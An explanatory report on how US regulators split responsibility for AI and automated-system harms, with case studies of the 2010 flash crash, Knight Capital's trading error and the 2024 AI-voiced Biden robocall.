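# How US Regulators Divide Responsibility for AI Incidents That Cross Sectors

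## How the United States divides responsibility for AI among regulators

The United States has no agency for artificial intelligence and no comprehensive federal statute on it. When an AI system injures a patient, misleads a customer or disrupts a market, the response falls to agencies that Congress set up for other purposes, such as regulating medicines, stock trading, telephone calls, cars or advertising. Six of these agencies matter most for AI. Many AI incidents fall partly under the jurisdiction of several agencies, and some fall under none, so working out who is responsible for an AI harm starts with what each agency has the legal power to do.

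Federal agencies get their power from Congress. Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024) explain in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* that each agency works under an "organic statute", a law that grants it certain powers and defines the area where it may use them. Within that area, an agency can typically write binding rules (after publishing a draft and answering public comments), demand documents, and bring enforcement cases. It can do very little outside that area, however bad the harm. The fact that brings an event within an agency's area is its jurisdictional trigger, and different agencies have different kinds of triggers.

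| Agency | Jurisdictional trigger | What it can order | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A product whose maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body | Review before sale; recall of dangerous devices; seizures and injunctions through a court | Doctors' own practice of medicine; general wellness software; some software that only advises clinicians |
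| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A security, or a firm that issues, trades or advises on securities | Disclosure; trading halts; industry bars; fraud penalties and surrender of profits through a court | Most futures; harm with no link to a security or an investor |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | Futures, swaps and other derivatives, and the firms that deal in them | Registration; trading bans; limits on positions; penalties | Shares and bonds; most cash sales of commodities, apart from fraud and manipulation |
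| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Interstate communication by wire or radio, including telephone calls | License conditions; call blocking by carriers; fines that the Justice Department must collect in court | Most of what websites and apps carry; uses of AI in medicine or finance |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | A motor vehicle or its equipment | Safety standards; recalls; crash reports | Driver licensing, traffic law and permits for driverless services, which belong to the states |
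| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Unfair or deceptive conduct by a business | Documents and testimony; orders to stop; injunctions through a court; penalties mainly for breaking an order or rule | Banks, airlines, common carriers acting as such, most nonprofits, insurance that states regulate |

None of these triggers depends on whether a product contains AI, but some depend on choices the company makes. The FDA's trigger is intended use, which the agency infers largely from the maker's claims. A program marketed for spotting strokes is therefore a medical device, while a very similar program marketed for summarizing notes may not be. This means a company can to some extent choose its regulator through its marketing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, by contrast, publishes guidance on AI risk for every sector but cannot require anyone to follow it.

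### The general rule against unfair or deceptive practices

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. It comes closest to a general law on AI harm because almost any company can engage in such practices. Deception and unfairness are separate tests, and the FTC needs to prove only one.

The FTC (1983) set out three elements of deception in a policy statement to Congress. First, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, though the FTC need not show that it actually misled anyone. Second, the FTC considers the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If a company targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers the standpoint of a reasonable member of that group. Third, the representation, omission or practice must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect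 what people buy or do. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material, so it would presume that a company's advertising claim that its chatbot is safe for teenagers is material.

Unfairness has its own three-part test, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1994 and the FTC (2025) restates in an overview of its powers. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers; consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid the injury; and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. The test doesn't require a false statement, so an AI product that did exactly what its maker promised could still be unfair. A bystander who never read a company's advertising or used its product is hard to fit into a deception case, so the FTC would have to argue unfairness.

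What counts as deception is still changing. The National Law Review's *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators* (2026) reports that on July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement about AI companies that manipulate a system's behavior against consumers' reasonable expectations of objectivity and accuracy. The proposal focuses on what companies state or imply about what their models do.

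Section 5 is broad, but the FTC's remedies under it are limited. In a consumer protection investigation, the agency can issue a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena that compels documents, testimony or written answers before any lawsuit. It can then bring a complaint before its own administrative judge, and the company may settle by accepting a consent order, which imposes binding duties without an admission of liability. A first violation of Section 5 by itself generally carries no fine. Only a federal court can impose penalties, and only when a company breaks an existing order or rule. Refunds for consumers are also hard to get. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency cannot use its main injunction power to recover money. The agency can still seek refunds after an administrative order, but it must prove that a reasonable person would have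 known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

Congress also exempted several kinds of business from Section 5. The U.S. Code (2018) lists banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions, common carriers, domestic and foreign airlines, and businesses insofar as they come under a 1921 law on meatpacking and stockyards. The FTC's power over corporations is also limited to those that operate for their own profit or their members' profit, which excludes most charities and universities. The exempt businesses mostly have their own regulators. Bank supervisors, for example, can examine how a bank uses AI, but they have little authority over a harm that starts with a bank's chatbot and ends in a hospital.

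The exclusion for common carriers, meaning businesses such as telephone companies that must serve the public on equal terms, was harder to interpret because it could cover either the whole company or only its carrier services. AT&T sold both telephone service, which the FCC regulated, and mobile internet access, which the FCC was about to stop treating as a carrier service. If the exclusion covered the whole company, neither the FCC nor the FTC would police its internet business. Congressional Research Service's *Net Neutrality* (2018) describes how the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, avoided that result. The judges noticed that Section 5 excludes banks that another provision of law "describes" but excludes carriers only when they are "subject" to communications or transport law. They concluded that a carrier is exempt from FTC authority only for its carrier services, though the same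 reasoning exempts a bank for everything it does.

Under a 1945 federal statute, the FTC Act applies to insurance only to the extent that state law does not regulate it. In 1960, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument of a Nebraska company, which sold health insurance by mail across the country, that Nebraska's supervision was enough to prevent the FTC from regulating it. The Court held that only regulation by the state where the deception takes place and has its impact displaces the federal law. So if an insurer uses an algorithm to deny claims in thirty states, the FTC's power may differ from state to state.

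### Gaps and overlaps

The triggers can combine, as in a hypothetical case where a company sells a voice assistant that telephones elderly customers, tells them how much heart medicine to take and recommends funds for their savings. If it gives wrong doses and bad investment advice, the FDA could act because the maker intended the product for treatment, the SEC because it advised on securities, the FCC because it placed calls with an artificial voice, and the FTC because the company advertised it as reliable. This is an overlap, a harm for which two or more agencies have power to act. If a volunteer group instead gives the same software away with no claims about its purpose, a user who types a question about heart pills could get the same wrong dose, but there would be no telephone call, security, intended medical use or for-profit business. This is a gap, a harm for which no agency has both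 the legal power and a duty to act. Both the overlap and the gap result from fragmentation, the division of one problem among several agencies.

The word "duty" in that definition matters because courts will generally not review an agency's decision to leave a violation alone, as the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Four agencies might each have power over the voice assistant and each assume that another will handle the case, which would leave the customers no better off than the volunteers' user. Sharma and Rozenshtein add that agencies may also fail to act because they depend on Congress for money and struggle to hire AI specialists at government salaries.

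Agencies have several ways to divide a shared case. In a referral, one agency passes the case to another that has powers the first lacks. The FCC, for instance, must send an unpaid fine to the Justice Department because the FCC cannot sue to collect it. A memorandum of understanding is a written agreement on sharing information or dividing work, and is usually not enforceable in court. The FTC and FCC signed one in 2015 covering areas where their powers overlap. Unlike a memorandum, a joint rule binds companies. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the SEC and CFTC to jointly define which swaps each would regulate, and they issued the definitions in 2012.

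When several agencies share a problem, a law or agreement sometimes names a lead agency to take charge. A 2016 presidential directive on major cyber incidents gave the Justice Department, working through the FBI, the lead in investigating the attackers, and the Department of Homeland Security the lead in helping victims protect their systems. Where no agency leads, agencies may run parallel proceedings, which are separate cases on the same facts. For example, the SEC can file a civil suit over a stock fraud in the same month that the Justice Department brings a criminal prosecution. The Supreme Court accepted this practice in *United States v. Kordel* (1970). The government had questioned a company's officers in a civil action over its products and later prosecuted them. The justices warned, however, against bringing a civil case solely to gather evidence for a criminal one.

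All of these arrangements depend on someone noticing that an incident falls partly under another agency's authority. The Justice Department has recently tried to centralize at least its own share of the work. Dille (2026) reported in November, in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, that a new group would coordinate the department's criminal and civil AI enforcement and be its main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

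### States, private plaintiffs and the federal challenge to state laws

State law covers part of what the federal agencies miss. A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can enforce its consumer protection statute, and most of these statutes resemble Section 5. Attorneys general can also use privacy, civil rights, data security and child safety laws where no AI statute applies, according to the National Law Review. They often act together. In August 2025 a bipartisan group of 44 wrote to major AI companies about chatbots and children, warning that they were ready to use those powers. State consumer laws also have gaps, however, such as exemptions in some states for conduct that another regulator already supervises.

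Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so private plaintiffs rely on negligence, product liability and state consumer law. *Fragmented AI Regulation and Litigation Activity is Accelerating* (Today's General Counsel, 2026) lists antitrust, copyright, securities fraud, biometric privacy and employment discrimination among the other theories now used against AI companies. A lawsuit can bring compensation, which many agency cases do not. But a plaintiff in federal court has to show a concrete injury, as Sharma and Rozenshtein point out, whereas an agency can act on a risk before anyone is hurt. Public enforcers therefore matter more when harm is spread thinly, such as when a million people each lose a few dollars or a little privacy.

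The federal government is meanwhile trying to remove some of the state laws. An executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. The Attorney General's memorandum of January 9, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), created a group in the Justice Department whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with that policy. Its lawyers may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations override it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason. This task force is separate from the enforcement group of November 2026, so the department can prosecute a company in one case and side with it against a state in another.

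The task force cannot cancel a state law alone. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts this approach with statutes such as the Airline Deregulation Act, in which Congress itself limited what states could do. To block a state law through the task force, the Commerce Department must identify and refer the law, the Justice Department must go to court, and a judge must grant an injunction. The developer xAI sued on April 9, 2026 over a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", and Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported the federal intervention about two weeks later. The Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. According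 to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, this appeared to be the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the executive order.

Colorado had repealed the law by July, but a federal proposal still singled it out, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Congress could settle the matter more firmly. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, and would require large developers to address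 and disclose catastrophic risks. The draft at least offers a federal duty in exchange for the state ones, whereas a court victory for the task force would add no federal duty and could leave no law covering a harm that a state now covers.

### What the Supreme Court has changed

Recent Supreme Court decisions have changed how agencies use their powers. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that the SEC cannot use in-house judges to impose fines for securities fraud, because the accused has a right to a jury. Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains how far that principle extends. In 2024, the FCC fined four carriers a total of nearly $200 million, including about $57 million for AT&T, after news reports in 2018 revealed abuses of cell phone customers' location data. In June 2026, the Court upheld the FCC's procedure by eight votes to one because the fines are not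 binding. A carrier may decline to pay and wait for the Justice Department to prove the case from scratch before a jury. The department has its own budget and priorities, so it may never bring that case.

The SEC did better in a second June decision, on illegal profits. JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026) describes how Ongkaruck Sripetch, a penny-stock trader, resisted a demand for $4.1 million by arguing that the SEC had shown no measurable loss to his victims. The Court held that such a claim depends on the wrongdoer's gain rather than the victims' loss. That could help the SEC when an AI trading scheme spreads losses across thousands of investors.

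Agencies have also lost an advantage in disputes over what their statutes mean. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice, and other decisions require clear authority from Congress before an agency settles a question of major economic or political importance. An agency that wants to extend a trigger written decades ago to a new kind of AI product now has to persuade a judge that its reading is the best one.

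The change in commissions' independence from the president may matter most. For ninety years a president could remove an FTC commissioner only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes the 6–3 decision of June 29, 2026 that struck down that protection and overruled the 1935 precedent behind it. In a separate case the same day, the Court kept the protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, but the president can now probably remove members of dozens of other commissions at will. This gives a president much more power to make the FTC, SEC and FCC work together on an AI incident, or to make them leave a company alone.

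## The 2010 flash crash: automated trading across two market regulators

During the flash crash on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell 5% to 6% in under five minutes and regained most of the loss within about twenty, with no news to explain either move. The crash predates today's AI, but automated trading programs drove much of it. It began in a market that the CFTC oversees, and its strangest effects were in markets that the SEC oversees.

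The CFTC and the SEC each regulate one of two almost identical investments. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. It trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which the CFTC regulates. SPY is a fund that holds shares of the same companies and itself trades like a share, so it falls under the SEC. Traders called arbitrageurs buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other, so a fall in the E-mini's price reaches the stock exchanges almost at once.

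### The afternoon of May 6

Investors had been nervous all day because of bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against further falls. SEC and CFTC staff later reconstructed the sale in a joint report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote in *The Flash Crash*, a study of the trading records. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The staff noted that the company had made a similar sale within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours on that occasion, compared with about twenty minutes on May 6.

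The early buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often and hold little at a time. Arbitrageurs also bought E-minis and simultaneously sold SPY or individual shares, which moved the selling pressure from the CFTC's market into the SEC's. The high-frequency traders soon held about as much as they were willing to and started selling too. By 2:45:28, the waiting orders to buy E-minis had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day.

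At that point an automatic safeguard at the CME paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders, but no trades could go through. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its earlier price. The fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. It kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, so it sold more than half of the total after the worst of the price fall.

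Individual shares fared worse than the index. Many firms' trading programs had shut off automatically when prices moved sharply, which left few buyers. Some sell orders met only "stub quotes", prices such as one cent that dealers posted because they had to quote something. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50 (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*). Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Many of the orders came from small investors. The stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, agreed afterwards to cancel those trades, but sales at half price stood because they fell short of the 60% cutoff.

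Neither agency intervened during these events. An exchange's software triggered the pause, and the exchanges and FINRA canceled the trades.

### How an order tied to volume can speed itself up

A volume target normally keeps a large order from swamping a quiet market. It works badly when repeated trading of the same contracts drives up volume. CME Group recorded 73,880 E-mini contracts traded between 2:30 and 2:35, 161,723 in the next five minutes and 247,653 in the five after that. On those averages, a 9% target raised the pace of selling from about 1,300 contracts a minute to about 4,500 while the price was falling.

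The sale itself created some of that volume. Suppose everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands six times within the minute as fast traders pass it on. Total volume each minute is then 10,000 plus 6 × 9% of the previous minute's volume.

| Minute | Contracts the program sells | Total volume |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 900 | 15,400 |
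| 2 | 1,386 | 18,316 |
| 3 | 1,648 | 19,891 |
| Eventually | 1,957 | 21,739 |

The program ends up selling more than twice as fast as it began, although nobody else's interest in trading has changed. If each contract changes hands only once, the effect is slight, and the program's selling rate settles at 989 contracts a minute. If each changes hands twelve times, the program sells faster every minute until it finishes or something stops it, because 12 × 9% is more than 100%. A minimum price or a fixed cap on contracts sold per minute would have broken this loop.

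The table uses invented numbers, but high-frequency traders did pass contracts back and forth among themselves during the crash. The joint report found that in fourteen seconds just before the pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts while their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The report called this a "hot potato" effect.

### The joint report and its critics

The two agencies' staffs published preliminary findings on May 18, 2010, and their final report on September 30, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. They had to analyze data on more than 19 billion shares traded that day and the best quotes for over 7,800 securities at every millisecond, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010). The staffs concluded that the large sale had set off a shortage of buyers in the E-mini, where the market was already thin, and that there was a second shortage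 in individual shares when trading firms withdrew. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he issued as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit".

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some traders doubted this explanation, especially the hot potato account. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund company's program had never used orders that execute immediately against waiting buyers, which would make it hard to blame for pushing the price down. Two economists, Menkveld and Yueshen, later obtained the fund company's data and found that half of its orders were market orders, which do execute immediately, contradicting Nanex's claim that the program never used them.

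The order to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts was far more than intermediaries had the capacity to hold. This answers another objection, that the sale was too small because it made up less than 2% of the E-mini contracts traded that day. Daily volume is a poor measure of that capacity because traders resell most of what they buy within minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues measured how much intermediaries were prepared to hold, using records of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6. The records covered over 15,000 accounts, which they sorted by behavior on the three days before the crash. The 16 high-frequency accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, or more than 6,000 together with slower market makers.

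Kirilenko and colleagues used the same records to compare, second by second, how high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices. They found the same pattern during the crash as on the previous days, which is evidence against the popular idea that these traders caused the crash by changing their behavior. The slower market makers' pattern did change. The high-frequency traders worsened the crash shortly before the pause, when they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts as prices dropped further. As far as the trading records show, their programs were working normally.

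This is good evidence for the joint report's account, but it isn't independent. All four economists had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the joint report relied partly on an early version of their study. Their data also covered only completed trades, so it left out cancelled orders. The only prosecution to come out of the crash was based on orders of that kind.

### No penalty for the seller, and charges for Navinder Sarao

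Press reports identified the fund company as Waddell & Reed. NBC5 reported that Gary Gensler, then the CFTC's chairman, told Congress there was no suggestion the seller had done anything wrong. Neither agency penalized the company. Hedging is legal, and manipulation requires intent. Together, the two agencies oversaw every market involved, but neither had a rule against selling $4.1 billion of futures with no limit on price.

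On April 21, 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader who worked from his parents' London home. The same day, the CFTC (2015) unsealed a civil case against him and the Justice Department unsealed a criminal one. Both accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders about supply and demand.

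The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) describes how Sarao's trading program worked. He had asked a software company to adapt an ordinary trading program so that it kept four to six very large sell orders on display, usually at least three price steps away from the best offer. Other traders could see these orders, but almost none would execute. The program moved them whenever the market moved. On May 6 it ran without a break from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m., and by the end it was offering 3,600 contracts, nearly as many as all the waiting buy orders combined. The CFTC alleged that this contributed to the conditions behind the crash, but not that it caused the crash. Congress's explicit ban on spoofing took effect only in July 2011, so for the day of the crash the CFTC had to rely on older provisions against price manipulation.

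Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), he agreed to forfeit almost $13 million and helped prosecutors with other cases, and in January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention. He had already spent four months in a London jail. Neither offense requires proof that he caused the crash, so the plea did not settle how much he had contributed to it.

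Aldrich and colleagues tested whether Sarao's orders could have caused the crash, using data that Kirilenko's group lacked. They had the full visible order book for the E-mini at each millisecond, including cancelled orders. In the hour before the crash, they found a heavy surplus of sell orders far from the current price, which is consistent with spoofing. But surpluses at that distance had little or no relationship with later price movements. They judged it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash, and thought the joint report's explanation was sufficient. They could not rule out that some trading programs reacted to distant orders, because nobody outside the firms that ran those programs knows how they worked.

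Two details in the CFTC's account also suggest that Sarao played a small role. His program withdrew its sell orders at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall, which should have eased the pressure (though he kept placing smaller spoof orders by hand until 2:45). The program also ran on more than 400 trading days, of which May 6 was only one. Sarao may well have made a fragile market more fragile, but he was probably not the main cause of the crash, although he was the only person the authorities punished in connection with it. The company whose order probably set off the crash had broken no rule.

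### Knight Capital: one firm, one market, one rule

A software failure two years later was much simpler to deal with. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a large broker, installed new trading software but missed one of its eight servers, where obsolete code started running again. While filling 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent about four million orders in 45 minutes and traded more than 397 million shares, according to City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). The firm lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

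On October 16, 2013, the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight Capital, its first case under the market access rule it had adopted in 2010 after the flash crash. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that brokers with direct access to an exchange must maintain controls reasonably designed to manage the risks of that access. The SEC therefore only had to show that Knight's controls were inadequate, not that Knight meant any harm or how its orders had interacted with everyone else's. It helped that Knight was a registered broker, that its orders were for shares, and that the losses fell mostly on Knight itself. The losses hurt Knight far more than the fine, which came to less than 3% of them.

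The rule covers brokers' access to securities markets, not futures markets. The CFTC proposed comparable duties for automated futures traders in 2015 but withdrew the proposal in 2020 and instead required futures exchanges to have their own rules against disruptive electronic trading. An error like Knight's in E-minis would therefore be subject to different safeguards than the same error in SPY.

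### What regulators built afterwards

The quickest reform was to expand circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large price move. A market-wide halt already existed in 2010, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and after 2:30 p.m. even a fall that large would not have triggered it. In June 2010 the SEC approved five-minute pauses for individual large stocks that moved 10% within five minutes. Since 2013, price bands have prevented trades too far from a share's recent average, and market-wide halts, which also stop trading in stock-index futures, have begun at a 7% fall in the S&P 500. The market-wide halts took effect on four days in March 2020, during the pandemic sell-off, and worked across both agencies' markets.

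The CME's five-second pause was the model for much of this, but its role in the recovery is less certain than it seems. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of SPY trades were increasingly delayed during the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began marking the trades as late, and prices began to recover at about the same time. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. The finding was preliminary, but if it is right, pausing futures trading would do little good while the share data remained wrong.

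Reconstructing a crash has proved harder for regulators than halting one. In 2012 the SEC ordered the stock exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database that follows every order in US shares and listed options from entry to execution or cancellation. Firms began reporting to it in 2020. It would let the SEC reconstruct the stock market's side of May 6 far faster than the staffs could in 2010. It does not include futures, so it would miss the E-mini sale and Sarao's orders. In 2025, after objections about privacy, the SEC also stopped requiring firms to report customers' names and addresses to the database.

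The agencies still have to exchange data to combine information on share and futures trading. Their chairmen signed the latest agreement, the SEC and CFTC's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), on March 11, replacing one from 2018. The agencies agreed to share data on request about a specific incident, to consult at the start of any investigation where their powers may overlap, and to work toward compatible data standards "where feasible". They also promised to reject a "turf war" mentality. Orrick's *CFTC and SEC announce memorandum of understanding on regulatory harmonization* (2026) describes a Joint Harmonization Initiative that they set up alongside the agreement. Its tasks include clarifying product definitions and easing the burden on firms that register with both agencies.

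The memorandum is not binding. Each agency shares information at its "sole discretion", and either can withdraw with 30 days' notice. After another flash crash, the SEC could open its own database and ask the CFTC for the rest of the data. That is a real improvement on 2010, but someone must first suspect that the other market is relevant. The memorandum does not create a single, continuous view of both markets that might reveal a problem as it spreads.

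It also contains no provision on AI trading agents, although the agencies acknowledge in it that automated systems increasingly blur the boundary between their jurisdictions. CFTC staff had addressed AI more directly in December 2024, when they reminded the firms and exchanges they oversee that existing duties apply whether or not they use AI. The SEC had proposed rules in 2023 on brokers and advisers whose predictive software might favor the firm over its clients, but it withdrew them in June 2025. Both efforts were aimed at businesses that register with the agencies, and Sarao never registered with the CFTC.

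## The fake Biden robocall: telephone, election and criminal law

On the evening of Sunday, January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people in the state received a phone call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The voice complained of "a bunch of malarkey", a favorite word of Biden's, and told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election". Biden had not recorded the message, and voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. The robocall broke rules that several authorities could enforce, so it is a more favorable test of overlapping powers than the flash crash, in which the company whose order probably started the trouble had broken no rule.

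### How the call reached voters

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs what he did next from emails, subpoenas and a recorded interview. On Saturday, January 20, he sent the script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician, who made the recording on the website of ElevenLabs, a voice-generation company. Kramer received two versions the same day, and his father paid the magician $150.

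Kramer had also hired Voice Broadcasting, which plays recorded messages to lists of telephone numbers, and given it a list of likely Democratic voters. Voice Broadcasting used the equipment of Life Corporation, which had the same owners. Lingo Telecom was the first carrier to put many of the calls onto the telephone network. By 7:12 p.m. on Sunday, Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls.

Voters' phones showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, whom CyberScoop identified as a former state Democratic official running a write-in campaign for Biden. Kramer had found her number in a public Federal Election Commission filing. Telephone regulators call a false caller ID "spoofing", a different practice from the spoofing of market orders that Navinder Sarao admitted. A confused voter called Sullivan back at 6:17 p.m. She had received ten more calls by about 8 p.m., and she reported the matter to the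 state attorney general's office on Monday morning.

Kramer told the magician that nobody could trace a spoofed call, but the authorities traced the calls to him in 17 days. The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium that traces illegal robocalls under a 2019 federal law, identified Lingo by the end of January. Lingo named Life as the source of the calls, and in its reply to an FCC subpoena on February 7, Life named Voice Broadcasting and its client, Kramer. The magician went public on February 23, and Kramer admitted his role three days later.

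The FCC coordinated its investigation with the Justice Department, the New Hampshire attorney general and a task force of 51 attorneys general. On February 6, the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls and told other carriers that they could block all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo failed to act within 48 hours. That same day, New Hampshire ordered Life to stop violating state election law.

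| Link in the chain | Part in the call | Who had power over it |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | Wrote the script; chose the voters and the false number | FCC, because the ban on false caller ID covers anyone; New Hampshire's attorney general and criminal courts; voters who sued; the Federal Election Commission only if he acted for a candidate |
| The magician | Generated the voice | New Hampshire, if he knew the plan |
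| ElevenLabs | Supplied the voice software | No telephone or election agency; possibly the FTC under Section 5 |
| Voice Broadcasting and Life | Placed the calls | FCC; state attorneys general; voters who sued |
| Lingo Telecom | Put calls onto the network | FCC, which regulates carriers; state attorneys general; voters who sued |

### The ruling on AI voices

On February 8, 2024, the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law that restricts calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The ruling could take effect at once because the agency was interpreting an existing law. It applies even when a live person operates the artificial voice to make it seem that they are speaking, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC confirms TCPA artificial or prerecorded voice restrictions apply to AI technologies* (2024).

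Callers may use AI voices in robocalls if they meet the same conditions as for any other artificial or recorded voice, which for most calls to cell phones means getting consent first. The FCC (2024) overstated the restriction when it announced in a press release that it had made AI voices in robocalls illegal, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024). People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful, and state attorneys general can also sue.

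The ruling made little difference to the legal status of Kramer's call. His message was "prerecorded", so it would have needed the same consent if a human impressionist had voiced it. The ruling matters more for AI systems that hold live conversations, because those calls may contain no recording. Trial judges in private lawsuits do not have to follow the ruling, because the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) that the FCC's reading of the 1991 law does not bind them. A judge would probably agree that a cloned voice is artificial, but a defendant can argue otherwise.

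The FCC may also weaken the protection. On August 31, 2026, the conservative group Club for Growth asked it to let political callers use recorded or AI voices in calls to cell phones without consent, and the FCC (2026) invited comments until October 19. Callers would have to offer an opt-out and could call each person no more than three times in 30 days. *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reported the group's argument that political callers can already make such calls to landlines, and that the change would help campaigns reach voters in more languages. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". The request was still pending on October 20, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). If the FCC grants it, false caller ID will remain illegal, but cell phone owners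 will lose their simplest ground for suing over an unwanted political call.

### Why the fine rested on caller ID

On September 26, 2024, the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009. That law bans knowingly displaying misleading caller ID with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC verified 3,000 of the spoofed calls, set a base fine of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious.

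Kramer's offense under the caller ID law was displaying Sullivan's number. The FCC treated the cloned voice as evidence that he meant to deceive people. If he had played the same recording from his own number, he would not have violated this law.

The FCC could probably have used the 1991 law instead. Swenson recalls that the FCC used it to fine two conservative activists, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, about $5.1 million for 2020 calls that falsely warned voters they could be arrested if they voted by mail. But that law is more lenient about political calls to landlines, so the FCC would have had to sort Kramer's calls by type of line and establish who had consented. The caller ID case was easier to prove because Kramer had instructed Voice Broadcasting in writing to display Sullivan's number, and he told investigators that using it was "a deliberate move".

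Kramer's reasons are less clear. He said he wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI, and this fits with his telling investigators that he picked Sullivan for her media contacts. Most of his other conduct suggests that he hoped to avoid discovery. The morning after the calls, he sent the magician a link to a news story with the message "shhhhhhh". The magician also said he had been told to delete their emails. The FCC did not have to show that the call had kept anyone from voting, because the law requires only an intent to defraud or cause harm.

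Kramer never contested the fine, and there is no public sign that he has paid it. CyberScoop reported that he had 30 days to pay before the FCC would turn to the Justice Department for collection. In June 2025 officials said the penalty still stood, according to WMUR's *Man found not guilty on all charges at trial over AI robocalls* (2025), but the Justice Department does not appear to have sued him to collect it.

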